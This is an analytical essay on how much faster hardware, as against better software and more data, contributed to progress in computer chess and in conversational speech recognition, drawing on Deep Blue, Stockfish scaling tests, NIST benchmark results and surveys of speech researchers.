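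The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 480 chess chips. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives the speed of each as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, which adds up to about a billion for the whole machine. In practice it averaged 200 million, presumably because processors searching the same tree sometimes wait for each other or repeat work. At the tournament pace of about three minutes a move, it examined some 36 billion positions before each move. That is roughly 6 to the power 13.6, which agrees well with Deep Blue's average search depth of fourteen half-moves.

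Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov, who then won three and drew two. In May 1997 an improved version lost the first game, won the second, drew three and won the last. Chess machines had improved in more than speed over the years. Deep Blue had a large store of openings and endings, and its designers had tuned its scoring of positions with the help of grandmasters. Hsu called the speed of the chips secondary, though still important.

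Deep Blue was also far ahead of the hardware curve. Moravec estimated that an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so it would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's search. On tasks other than chess, Deep Blue offered only about 1,000 MIPS. Home computers, which the curve describes much better, didn't run programs of Kasparov's strength until about 2005. A forecast based on the price of ordinary computing would therefore have been about eight years late, because IBM paid for special chips.

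### How much is a doubling worth?

Moravec's chart of chess ratings rises from about 800 in 1956 to just over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences that the machines could explore grew ten-million-fold. Ten million is 23.3 doublings, so if speed caused the whole 1,900-point rise, each doubling added about 80 points on average. Moravec put most weight on the extra search, but he also listed a handful of good ideas, better scoring and stored openings and endings.

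Ken Thompson (not the Thompson of the 2022 paper on computing power) isolated the effect of speed in the 1970s by playing versions of the same program, Belle, against each other at different search depths. Grace reports that each extra half-move of search added around 200 rating points for versions rated between 1,400 and 2,000. If each extra half-move takes six times the computing, that is about 77 points per doubling, almost exactly the figure from Moravec's chart. But the matches were only twenty games long, which leaves an uncertainty of nearly 100 points on each step. The gains also began to shrink above 2,000 points, and programs of that strength were still about 800 points short of Kasparov.

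A much longer series of tests shows how far the gains can shrink. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, took Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, and matched it against a copy of itself with half the thinking time. Hippke then halved the time again and again, playing 100 games at each of the longer thinking times and 1,000 at the shorter ones. Averaging the results over groups of four doublings gives:

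| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,300 | 1,903 to 2,802 | 225 points |
| 68,300 to 1.1 million | 2,802 to 3,205 | 101 points |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3,205 to 3,302 | 24 points |

The program was the same throughout, yet a doubling added about nine times as many rating points at the bottom of the range as at the top. Part of the difference may come from the method, since matches between versions of one program tend to exaggerate rating gaps. Where the gains fall off also depends on the program. The gains for Houdini 3, from 2013, didn't drop below 70 points per doubling until about 4 million positions a move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8.

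Although each program's gains flatten out like this, the historical record looks much like a straight line, probably because programmers kept rewriting their programs to suit faster machines. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano treats this adaptation as a separate source of progress. His *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) distinguishes software that is simply better from software that is better only on large machines. To tell them apart, he proposed running a new program on an old computer and an old program on a new one.

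### New programs on old computers

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, had already tried the first half of that experiment with Stockfish 8, and estimated that it could play at Kasparov's level on a 1994 computer, the figure Thompson and colleagues cited. A year later Hippke replaced general measures of processor speed with direct measurements of how many positions Stockfish could search on old processors, which moved the date to 1997. Even with the later date, an ordinary home computer running Stockfish would have matched Deep Blue in the same year. The home-computer programs available at the time did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

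The gap is even larger in positions searched. In Hippke's tests, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating at around 100,000 positions a move, a number Deep Blue searched in half a millisecond. Ratings from games between computers don't match human ratings exactly, but even if they were off by a few hundred points, Deep Blue would still have needed far more search to play at the same level.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) played Stockfish against Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, on the same modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that it was better but not by how much. Hippke therefore compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. Over those eight years, processors costing under $1,000 had become about eight times as fast at running Stockfish, but the 2013 version needed 32 times as much computing to match the 2021 version.

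Hardware contributed three doublings and software five, so hardware accounts for three-eighths of the progress. Hippke calculated hardware's share in rating points and got 30 to 50 per cent, depending on which rating list supplies the gap between the versions. All the games were fast, with at most 30 seconds for each player, and the newer version had a small neural network, added in 2020, to score positions.

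### Two ways to divide the credit

Thompson and colleagues attributed a much larger share of the improvement to hardware. They collected programs from 1957 to 2019, using ratings from games against people until 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. They then fitted a line to 31 programs, relating rating to the logarithm of positions searched per second. Each tenfold increase in speed was associated with 242 more points, or 73 per doubling, and differences in speed accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in rating. IBM's team had used a similar rule, 200 points for a tenfold increase, when planning the hardware needed to beat Kasparov.

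The 88 per cent probably overstates the effect of speed, because programs also improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledged this, saying that the contribution of computing power includes the changes in algorithms needed to harness it. In an appendix, they compared changes in rating with changes in speed, which removes the shared upward trend. The gain for a tenfold increase in speed fell to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and changes in speed explained only 3 per cent of the variation in rating changes. This test is probably too strict, because it counts only immediate gains from faster machines and the data are very noisy, but it leaves the size of the effect quite uncertain.

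Thompson and colleagues defended a causal reading on other grounds. They pointed out that engineers had shown by experiment that more computing improves results, and that organisations had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that belief. This is good evidence that speed helps, and the Belle and Stockfish tests confirm it, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in ratings came from speed.

Grace instead estimated the gain from faster hardware and attributed the rest to software. Her study covers chess and Go, logic puzzles, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. For chess she used several rating lists, which showed gains of about 50 points a year over four decades. In 2008 the Swedish rating list moved its programs to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average rating rose by 120 points. Software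 clearly mattered too, since the best program of 2006 was about 200 points weaker than a later version on equivalent hardware.

Grace concluded that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in chess, but called the estimates "very noisy". Across the six fields, she found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware.

The gap between Grace's estimate of half and the 88 per cent depends on how many rating points a doubling of computing power is worth. In the data of Thompson and colleagues, ratings rose 37.6 points a year and computing power grew 38 per cent a year, or a doubling about every 2.2 years. At 73 points per doubling, speed accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points. At 40 points per doubling, it accounts for 19, or half. The tests on fixed programs gave 24 to 225 points per doubling, depending on the program and how fast it was already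 running, so no single share can be right for the whole period. Grace's estimate seems the better rough figure, because she tried to allow for software separately.

### Why chess suited the argument

The rules of chess are exact. A program can generate every legal move without error and recognize checkmate with certainty, so looking further ahead gives it real information about the game. By the 1950s programmers also had a search method that could use whatever speed became available, and the main thing they needed was greater search depth. Game results also measured the ability directly, because a program that wins under tournament rules plays chess well.

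Chess programmers also got the fastest machines. Moravec believed that most AI programs were limited to about 1 MIPS of computing power until 1990, and he treated chess as the main visible exception. From 1960 on, IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel lent or built computers for chess programs, because a winning machine was worth millions of dollars in free advertising. Thompson and colleagues found that hardware costs peaked with the Kasparov matches and then fell.

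Even with all these advantages, the hardware curve didn't give precise dates. The ratings of individual programs scattered around the fitted line with a standard error of 180 points, equal to nearly five years of average progress. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast each machine would be would still typically have been off by that much.

Computing power predicted playing strength much less well in Go than in chess. A tenfold increase in computing went with a gain of 246 points, almost the same as in chess, but computing explained only 49 per cent of the variation, and the scatter was about 400 points. After one move by each player there are 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go, so Go programs could not search deeply, and programmers had no good way of scoring the positions a shallow search reached. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that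 a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat the best human players. Programmers found a much better search method in 2006, which judges a position by playing out many games from it, and ten years later AlphaGo combined that method with large neural networks to beat Lee Sedol.

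## Conversational speech recognition, 1988 to 2009

Moravec counted speech recognition among the fields held back by slow computers. Like a chess program, a speech recogniser searches through an enormous number of possibilities, in this case sentences, and keeps the one with the best score. But a chess program can rely on exact rules, while a recogniser takes its scores from statistics gathered from old recordings. If those statistics favour the wrong sentence, a more thorough search only makes the recogniser more likely to choose it.

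### From sound to words

Almost every leading recogniser from the 1980s to about 2011 was a hidden Markov model system. Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues (2006), in *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program*, describe the one that IBM entered in the US government's 2004 tests. It works roughly like this:

1. The program takes a slice of the recording every hundredth of a second and reduces it to about 40 numbers, which describe how much energy the sound has at low and high frequencies.
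2. It compares each slice with statistical models of speech sounds. IBM used 45 basic sounds, or phones; the word "cat" has three. Each phone passes through three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end, and every state has its own probability distribution over the 40 numbers. A vowel sounds different next to different consonants, so IBM kept separate versions of the states for different neighbours, about 21,500 in all, built from 849,000 bell curves.
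3. A pronouncing dictionary of 30,500 words lists the phones that make up each word.
4. A language model gives the probability of each word, given the three words before it. IBM estimated these probabilities by counting word sequences in telephone transcripts, broadcast news and web pages.
5. The program searches for the word sequence that scores best on sound and language together.

For a recording *A*, the program looks for the word sequence *W* that maximises P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*). The sound models and the dictionary give the first factor, and the language model gives the second. The second factor is usually why the program prints "recognise speech" and not "wreck a nice beach", which sounds almost the same.

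The states are "hidden" because the program receives only the sound and has to infer which state produced it. "Markov" means the model assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. Real speech breaks this assumption, since someone who starts a sentence fast and hoarse tends to finish it that way. But the assumption makes the search manageable, because the program can move through the recording slice by slice and keep only the best few routes into each state.

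Even so, the program has to drop routes that fall too far behind the leaders, and sometimes it drops the right one. A faster computer reduces these search errors because the program can keep more routes. By 2004 few were left. Chen and colleagues put them at 0.3 per cent in the main pass of an IBM system that ran as fast as people talk, while its overall error rate was 19.0 per cent. A faster machine running the same models would have made nearly all the same mistakes, because they came from the models. Hardware could still help, but mainly by allowing bigger models and more training recordings.

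### Counting the errors

To score a recogniser, testers line up its output with a careful human transcript and count the words it replaced (*S*), dropped (*D*) and inserted (*I*). If the transcript has *N* words, the word error rate is (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*. Suppose someone says "please call the office before noon" and the program prints "please call office be for noon". It dropped "the", replaced "before" with "be" and inserted "for". That makes three errors in six words, or 50 per cent.

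The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2000) published the same breakdown for a telephone test of 42,993 words. The best single system got 15.2 per cent of the words wrong, dropped 7.7 per cent and inserted 2.5 per cent, for a word error rate of 25.4 per cent. It made at least one mistake in about two-thirds of the utterances. It still got 77.1 per cent of the words right, because inserted words don't reduce the number of correct ones, so a phrase like "80 per cent accurate" is ambiguous unless the speaker says how they counted. Word error rate also weights all words equally, so dropping "the" raises it as much as dropping "not".

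### Twenty years of tests

NIST ran the main series of public tests, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded much of the research. Competing laboratories transcribed the same recordings, which they had not heard before, and NIST scored the results.

The first widely used test with a large vocabulary was Resource Management. People read out queries to a naval database, such as "List all cruisers and their fleet identifications", and the error rate fell from roughly 20 per cent to 3.6 per cent in about four years (Lippmann, 1997, *Speech recognition by machines and humans*). Laboratories then moved to sentences from business newspapers, and then to speech that nobody had read out for a test. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives the figures for radio and television news. Early figures for telephone conversations, in which two people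 chat about a set topic, come from ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University. Meetings came last, and *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation* (Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo) reports on microphones placed away from the speakers.

The hardware column below uses an assumed doubling time of 18 months for computing per dollar, the slow end of the range that Baker and colleagues gave for Moore's law. Nordhaus measured faster growth.

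| Year | Recordings | Best word error rate | Computing per dollar (1988 = 1) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Naval queries, read aloud | 3.6% | 4 | Lippmann |
| 1995 | Business news, read aloud | 6.6% | 25 | Lippmann |
| 1995 | Telephone (Switchboard) | 43% | 25 | ISIP |
| 1997 | Telephone (Switchboard-II and CallHome) | 44.9% | 64 | ISIP |
| 1997 | Broadcast news | 16.2% | 64 | Pallett and colleagues |
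| 1998 | Broadcast news, new recordings | 13.5% | 100 | Pallett and colleagues |
| 2000 | Telephone (Switchboard and CallHome) | 25.4% | 260 | NIST |
| 2003 | Telephone, new recordings | 20.4% | 1,000 | Chen and colleagues |
| 2004 | Telephone, new recordings | 15.2% | 1,600 | Chen and colleagues |
| 2007 | Conference meetings, distant microphones | 40.6% | 6,500 | Fiscus and colleagues |

From the first row to the last, the best error rate rose from 3.6 to 40.6 per cent while a dollar came to buy about 1,600 times as much computing. The error rate rose because the recordings had become much harder.

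No two rows use the same recordings, so no comparison between them is exact. The two broadcast news rows are the most comparable, with similar material a year apart. Read speech, telephone speech and meetings are different tasks, so a lower number on one is not evidence of progress on another.

Comparing the telephone rows directly is misleading. Dragon, the dictation company, had an error rate of 48.9 per cent in the autumn 1997 test. NIST later scored the company's 1998 system on the March 2000 test, and its error rate was 30.0 per cent. Dragon's engineers are unlikely to have removed nearly two-fifths of their errors in about a year, so the newer recordings were probably much easier. Easier recordings must also explain much of the fall in the lowest error rate from 44.9 to 25.4 per cent.

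Test sets differed in difficulty even within a single year. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that the American company BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI entered jointly in 2004. The system's word error rate was 16.0 per cent on that year's new recordings and 13.5 per cent on a second set that the sponsors kept for measuring progress from year to year. Error rates can therefore be compared safely only between systems tested on the same recordings.

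Laboratories were right to replace tests they had mastered, because researchers learn little from a task on which everybody does well, but the replacements make any single curve misleading. Errors on Resource Management fell by about a third a year. Extending that trend from 1991 would have given an error rate well under 1 per cent by 1995, but the best system that year had an error rate of 43 per cent on telephone conversation. A curve that followed whichever test was newest would have shown no progress.

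The low error rate on Resource Management had also depended on a grammar that listed which words could follow which, leaving the program about 60 choices for each word. Without the grammar, the program had to consider all 1,000 words each time, and Lippmann gives the best error rate as 17 per cent.

### Machines against people in 1997

Lippmann set the best machine result on each test beside what human listeners managed on the same or similar material:

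| Material | Best machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (share of strings with an error) | 0.72% | 0.009% |
| Naval queries, read aloud | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Business news, good microphone | 6.6% | about 0.4% |
| Business news, cheap microphone | about 24% | 0.8% |
| Telephone conversation | 43% | 4% |

The comparison makes the machines look better in one way, because Lippmann used the best recogniser for each task and no single system did well on all of them. It sometimes makes the people look better too, because the business news figures are majority votes of three listeners and the naval figure comes from one person, who missed three words in 2,561. These effects are small next to gaps of ten to eighty times.

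Lippmann cites an experiment by Mitch Weintraub in which people held spontaneous telephone conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. The recogniser's error rate was 52.6 per cent on the original conversations and 28.8 per cent on the read versions. The words were the same, so much of the difficulty lay in how people speak when they aren't reading. A program that takes dictation from a careful reader may therefore be nearly useless on a phone call, which casts doubt on the last of the three steps in the hardware argument, from good scores to the ability that people had in mind.

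Lippmann also thought that the machines relied too much on language statistics. People listening to nonsense sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", where context gave almost no help, got only 2 per cent of the test words wrong. He therefore called for basic research on modelling the sounds themselves, on noise and on spontaneous speech, and did not include faster computers in his recommendations.

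### Did accuracy stop improving in 2001?

In a May 2010 blog post, *Rest in Peas*, Fortner (2010) wrote that the accuracy of speech recognition "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80 per cent, while people reach as much as 98 per cent. He argued that earlier progress had come mainly from faster computers and more digital text. Both computing power and the supply of text kept growing after 2001, but "adding data or computing power made no difference". He added that researchers at Carnegie Mellon had checked again in 2006 and found no change. His evidence was a curve from NIST's graph of its test history.

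The economics blog EconLog (2010) cited the post as proof that raw computing power can't solve complex problems and that Kurzweil was too optimistic. A reader, Mark Bahner, objected that Fortner had picked out the Switchboard curve, which ended in 2002. A second curve for conversational speech continued to 2004 and was still falling.

Bahner was right about the dates. Fortner wrote that NIST last tested conversational speech in 2002, but NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists telephone tests in April 2002, spring 2003 and October 2004. The later tests matter because a curve that stops in 2002 can't show a plateau that began in 2001.

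The 2004 results contradict Fortner more directly, because two groups ran new systems on old recordings. On the 2003 test, that year's best system had an error rate of 20.4 per cent, and IBM's 2004 system had a rate of 16.1 per cent. The BBN and LIMSI system cut the rate on the fixed progress set from 17.5 to 13.5 per cent in a year. *The BBN RT04 English Broadcast News Transcription System* (Nguyen, Xiang and colleagues, 2005) reports about 22 per cent fewer errors on broadcast news than a year earlier.

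The claim about data fares no better. For the 2004 tests, organisers paid volunteers to phone in and talk to strangers about topics such as health, which gave the laboratories about six times as much transcribed speech as BBN had used before. Prasad and colleagues measured what this was worth on the 2003 test by adding the new material one piece at a time:

| Training material | Word error rate |
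|---|---|
| Old recordings (370 hours), old text | 24.6% |
| Old recordings, new transcripts added to the language model | 23.3% |
| All recordings (2,300 hours), old text | 23.0% |
| All recordings, new transcripts added to the language model | 21.5% |

BBN's better training methods and other refinements also lowered the error rate, but the added data accounted for about two-thirds of the company's total improvement over 2003. Nguyen and colleagues also named extra training recordings as the biggest contributor to improvement in broadcast news. IBM's engineers gave more credit to new methods, and called a new way of adjusting the sound features during training their most important advance. It lowered the error rate by about 1.4 points.

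It is harder to tell whether extra computing helped. The 2004 BBN and LIMSI system needed about 18 hours of processing per hour of speech, while its predecessor needed 480, so its gains can't have come from using more compute on each recording. But one pass of IBM's training over 2,000 hours of speech took more than 80 days of processor time, and BBN had to make an early stage of its training four times more efficient before it could work with so much material. Cheaper machines made it practical to train on the new recordings.

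Bahner, by contrast, gave hardware too much credit. He thought a computer with far more memory and a faster processor must improve recognition dramatically, "even if that software had not changed a bit". IBM's figure of 0.3 per cent for search errors is strong evidence against this view.

NIST's graph makes Fortner's mistake easy to understand. In the version that *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* reproduces, the vertical axis runs from 1 to 100 per cent in tenfold steps, so a drop from 20.4 to 16.1 per cent covers only a tenth of the distance between two gridlines. A year of good progress looks almost flat, and a reader who expected the line to fall steeply towards human performance would reasonably think progress had stalled.

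He was more accurate about how far the systems still had to go. The best telephone speech system of 2004 had an error rate of 15.2 per cent, nearly four times that of the human transcribers in Lippmann's comparison. He was also right that the basic methods were decades old.

Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, replied from the industry's side in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He said that accuracy means nothing without a defined task, and that tuned commercial systems got over 90 per cent of words right. This is true, but those systems mostly handled callers answering narrow questions, a task close to the easy end of the NIST tests.

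Pieraccini's account of the funding is more useful. Fortner had suggested that DARPA left because accuracy had stalled. According to Pieraccini, DARPA changed its priorities because of the attacks of September 2001 and put its money into interpreting huge volumes of foreign speech and text. Fortner's explanation also fits the dates poorly, since DARPA ran a programme for transcribing telephone calls and news from 2002 to 2004, after the supposed plateau had begun.

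### The gap after 2004

NIST's later transcription tests, in 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009, covered only meetings, so their error rates cannot be used as figures for telephone speech. In 2007 the lowest error rates with distant microphones were 40.6 per cent for conference meetings, 49.8 per cent for lectures and 48.4 per cent for coffee breaks. *Making the Most from Multiple Microphones in Meeting Recognition* gives error rates of 25 to 35 per cent for NIST's meeting tests. The 2007 rates are probably higher because they include stretches where up to four people talk at once.

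Sellers of dictation software reported steady gains in these years. Nuance, which had taken over Dragon's products, said that version 9 was 20 per cent more accurate than version 8, released in 2004. The speech scientist Roger Moore, in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, records similar announcements of 20 per cent for version 10 in 2008 and 15 per cent for version 11 in 2010. If each figure is a reduction in errors, together they would cut errors by almost half in six years. But the company was measuring its own product, for people dictating into a microphone.

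NIST's record doesn't show how much conversational telephone recognition improved between 2004 and 2009. At a doubling every 18 months, computing per dollar grew about tenfold over those five years, but there is no public NIST score on a fixed telephone test to compare with that growth. Fortner's plateau might be real for this later period, but the evidence he offered can't establish it, and his critics had no better evidence against it than product announcements.

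### What the researchers expected

In 1997 Roger Moore (no connection with the Gordon Moore of Moore's law) gave people at a leading speech recognition workshop a list of twelve possible events and asked them for the year in which each would happen, or "never". Moore (2005) explains in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* that the organisers kept the first results out of print because they feared the effect on funding agencies. He repeated the survey every six years, and Moore and Marxer (2023) bring together all five rounds in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*. The table shows the typical predicted wait for the twelve events and the answers for one of them, machines transcribing speech as accurately as an average human transcriber.

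| Survey | People who answered | Median wait, all twelve events | Median date for matching a human transcriber | Said this would never happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 13 years | 2020 | 9% |
| 2003 | 105 | 17 years | 2030 | 19% |
| 2009 | 127 | 19 years | 2035 | 19% |
| 2015 | 61 | 10 years | 2030 | 4% |
| 2021 | 21 | 9 years | 2030 | 0% |

Between 1997 and 2009, computing per dollar grew about 250-fold, assuming it doubled every 18 months. Over the same period, the date by which people with every professional reason to want the technology to succeed expected it to match a human transcriber moved back by fifteen years. Moore (2000), in *Spoken Language Technology*, did credit hardware, listing the "relentless increase in desktop computing power" among the causes of what he called apparent progress.

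The researchers were even more pessimistic about Kurzweil's forecast that people would create most of their text by speaking. In 2003, 47 per cent answered "never", and in 2009, the year for which he had predicted it, 56 per cent did. Bill Gates was closer to Kurzweil's view, and told students in 2008 that within five years more internet searches would be spoken than typed. One respondent to the 1997 survey answered every question with "in 10 years", and added that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would remain valid for the next 25.

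Surveys like this reflect respondents' mood as much as their knowledge. Fewer than half of attendees responded in 1997 and 2003, and only 21 people responded in 2021. In the 2009 survey, experience in the field made no difference to how optimistic people were.

The experts also failed to foresee the move to neural networks, which were already in the laboratory. In 2009, 29 per cent of them thought that most recognisers would never stop using hidden Markov models for the sounds of speech, and the median predicted date for the change was 2033. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, writes that by the end of the 2010s machines made fewer errors than professional transcribers on two of the field's most studied tests. That was about fifteen years ahead of the 2009 median. The people Moore surveyed in 2021 still put general equality with human transcribers at 2030,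 presumably because they were considering more kinds of speech than those two tests contain.

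## What extra computing bought speech recognisers, 1998 to 2004

Running a speech recogniser on the same recordings for a long time and a short time is one way to measure how much extra computing helps it. Several NIST evaluations between 1998 and 2004 came close to this by letting laboratories enter one system with no limit on its running time and a second that had to finish within a fixed multiple of the recordings' length.

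That multiple is the real-time factor, the processing time divided by the length of the recording. A system that takes ten hours to process one hour of speech runs at ten times real time, or 10xRT. Live dictation requires 1xRT or less. For the 1xRT category, NIST counted all the time used, including reading and writing files, according to *An Architecture for Rapid Decoding of Large Vocabulary Conversational Speech*, by Saon, Zweig and colleagues.

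The real-time factor measures time on a particular machine, so it is a poor guide to the number of operations unless the machine is known. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, a 10xRT system in 2004 did about 16 times as much arithmetic as one in 1998. The factor is therefore most useful for comparing systems from the same year.

### Broadcast news in 1998

In the 1998 test on radio and television news, the best system without a time limit had a word error rate of 13.5 per cent. Cambridge University and the company Entropic entered a system with a fairly tight time limit, which took 9.5 times the length of a recording to transcribe it. Odell, Woodland and Hain (1999) give its error rate as 16.1 per cent. That was 0.3 points higher than the rate for Cambridge's unlimited system of the year before, which *The 1998 HTK Broadcast News Transcription System*, by Woodland, Hain and colleagues,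 gives as 15.8 per cent.

The 1997 and 1998 recordings seem to have been about equally hard. Woodland and colleagues tested one stage of Cambridge's new unlimited system on both sets, and it got 14.3 per cent of the words wrong on the 1997 recordings and 14.2 per cent on the 1998 ones.

Cambridge's finished unlimited system had an error rate of 13.8 per cent, so its fast system made about 17 per cent more errors. The paper describes the unlimited system only as "computationally expensive", which is too vague to convert the gap into doublings of computing power, but it does show how the system used its time. The first pass over the recordings had an error rate of 19.9 per cent. Later passes adjusted the models to each speaker and used more detailed models of sounds and word sequences, which lowered the rate to 14.2 per cent. Cambridge then repeated the last of these passes twice with finer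 adjustments, but the rate stayed at 14.2 per cent. Combining the answers of two different sets of models lowered it to 13.8 per cent.

### Telephone calls in 2002 and 2003

For the 2002 telephone test Cambridge published error rates for four versions of its recogniser, along with their running times. Woodland, Evermann and colleagues (2002), in *CU-HTK April 2002 Switchboard System*, give these results on the same recordings:

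| Version | Real-time factor | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-down system with a much narrower search | 10 | 27.2% |
| One set of sound models | 67 | 26.7% |
| Three sets, answers combined | 165 | 24.8% |
| Six sets, answers combined | 320 | 23.9% |

The slowest version made 12 per cent fewer errors than the fastest. It took 32 times as long to run, but Cambridge timed the fastest version on a 1.6 GHz processor and the others on a 1 GHz one, so the real difference in computing was probably closer to 20 times. The last step in the table added 155 hours of processing for each hour of speech and removed about one error per hundred words.

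Hain, Woodland and colleagues (2003) explain in *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* how Cambridge made the fast version. They kept only the early stages of the full system, dropped steps that took a lot of computing for little gain, and made the program abandon unlikely sentences much sooner. The fast version was only half a point behind the 67xRT version.

Cambridge also scored three years of its systems on one fixed set of recordings, so the gain from more running time can be set beside the gain from a year's work:

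| Year | About 70xRT | About 300xRT |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 31.7% | 28.3% |
| 2001 | 30.2% | 27.3% |
| 2002 | 26.4% | 24.2% |

Across each row, about four times the running time removed 8 to 11 per cent of the errors. Down each column, the changes made between 2001 and 2002 removed 11 to 13 per cent. The 2002 10xRT system had an error rate of 27.0 per cent on these recordings, slightly lower than that of the 2001 300xRT system. Cambridge credited the improvement mainly to a better way of compressing the sound measurements (1.5 points), training that directly penalised wrong phones (1 point) and larger models (1 point).

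The gap between fast and slow systems had narrowed by the end of 2003. Evermann and Woodland (2003), in *Optimisation of Fast LVCSR Systems*, reported that the error rate of Cambridge's 10xRT system was 5 to 7 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of its full system, which ran at about 200xRT. At error rates a little over 20 per cent, that is between one and two more errors per hundred words.

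A twentyfold difference in computing is about 4.3 doublings, which take 6.5 years at 18 months each or 8.6 years at two years each. A laboratory that relied on faster machines alone to bring the full system down to 10xRT would have waited until about 2010 for one or two fewer errors per hundred words.

### Where the extra hours went

Evermann and Woodland's slides show why extra computing gained so little. The 10xRT system started with a rough transcript, which it used only to adjust to the speaker's voice. Spending three times as long on that transcript (1.5xRT, up from 0.48xRT) cut its error rate from 37.4 to 34.4 per cent, but after the next pass the error rates were 25.5 and 25.2 per cent. They used a middle setting for the evaluation, and concluded afterwards that they should have used the fastest one and spent the time elsewhere.

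The next pass produced a lattice, a network of plausible word sequences for later models to choose from. A bigger lattice takes longer to process and is more likely to contain the correct sentence, "but we probably won't find it anyway", according to the slides, because the models would still give a wrong sentence a better score. IBM's very low rate of search errors, described in the previous section, also suggests that mistakes came mainly from the models rather than the search.

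Combining the answers of several different models worked better, but this gain also shrank quickly. Cambridge's best single set of models had an error rate of 23.0 per cent on the 2002 test, the best pair 22.6 and the best three 22.4. The two sets used in 2003 produced identical transcripts for 60 per cent of the speech segments, so combining them could not help there. Cambridge trained a small program to spot such segments in advance. Skipping the second set of models on them cut the time for this stage by about a third and changed the error rate by less than 0.1 points.

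Extra computing time helped more when systems had very little of it. Chen and colleagues report that in the 2004 telephone test IBM's 1xRT system had an error rate of 19.0 per cent and its 10xRT system 15.2 per cent. Part of that gain came from a wider search. The first pass of the 1xRT system had to finish in 0.14xRT and got 28.7 per cent of the words wrong. What appear to be the same models got 26.7 per cent wrong when they searched more widely in the 10xRT system. The slower system also had time to use a second set of speaker-adjusted models and a language model with 100 million word sequences instead of 4 million.

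IBM's tenfold difference in computing works out at 6 or 7 per cent fewer errors per doubling, and Cambridge's twentyfold difference in 2003 at little more than 1 per cent. If hardware doubled every 18 months, running finished recognisers on faster machines would, crudely estimated, have removed roughly 1 to 4 per cent of the errors each year. Cambridge's improvement between 2001 and 2002 was about three times the top of that range.

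### Better results from a twenty-sixth of the time

The error rate of BBN and LIMSI's joint system on the fixed progress test fell from 17.5 per cent in 2003 to 13.5 per cent in 2004, a reduction of 22.8 per cent. It fell even though a new limit of 20xRT had cut the system's running time from 480xRT to 18.3xRT, about one twenty-sixth as long. The 2004 processors may have been somewhat faster, but that could account for only a small part of the cut in running time.

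Prasad and colleagues break down the gains for each partner's own recogniser, measured in points of word error rate on a set of development recordings:

| Change since 2003 | BBN | LIMSI |
|---|---|---|
| New telephone recordings and transcripts, with larger models to use them | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Better training methods and sound measurements | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Changes to the search | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Other modelling (word lengths at BBN, several sets of phones at LIMSI) | 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

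The new recordings account for about half of LIMSI's improvement, a smaller share than at BBN. LIMSI gained its 0.4 points from the search while making the search six times faster. It did so by producing a quick first transcript, using that to adjust the models, and doing the compute-heavy scoring only on a short list of candidates.

IBM's results are consistent with this. When its engineers increased the training speech from 360 to 2,100 hours, the error rate on the 2003 test fell from 30.2 to 25.9 per cent, a reduction of about 14 per cent. Roughly half of the gain came from better estimates of which words follow which, and half from better models of the sounds. Chen and colleagues judged the total gain to be about as large as the gain from all their new algorithms since 2003.

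More data also brought diminishing returns. In earlier Cambridge experiments, going from 20 to 60 hours of speech lowered the error rate by more than 4 points, but trebling the data again lowered it by only 1.6. Hain and colleagues warn that the smallest set lacked one type of call used in the test, which probably exaggerated the first gain. The match between training and test speech also mattered. Adding just 17 hours of mobile phone calls to 265 hours of mostly landline speech lowered the rate by 0.7 points. On broadcast news, Cambridge doubled its recordings from about 70 to 140 hours in 1998 and gained only 0.4 or 0.5 points once its other improvements were in place.

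### Computing used in training and experiments

These comparisons leave out a large part of what faster computers did for speech research, because a time limit applies only to the finished recogniser. Cambridge's 10xRT system used models that the laboratory had trained for its full system, and the training time didn't count towards the limit. Cheaper computing may have mattered most in the laboratory, where it shortened experiments. In *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, Baker and colleagues gave shorter experiments as their reason for calling Moore's law instrumental to progress since 1975.

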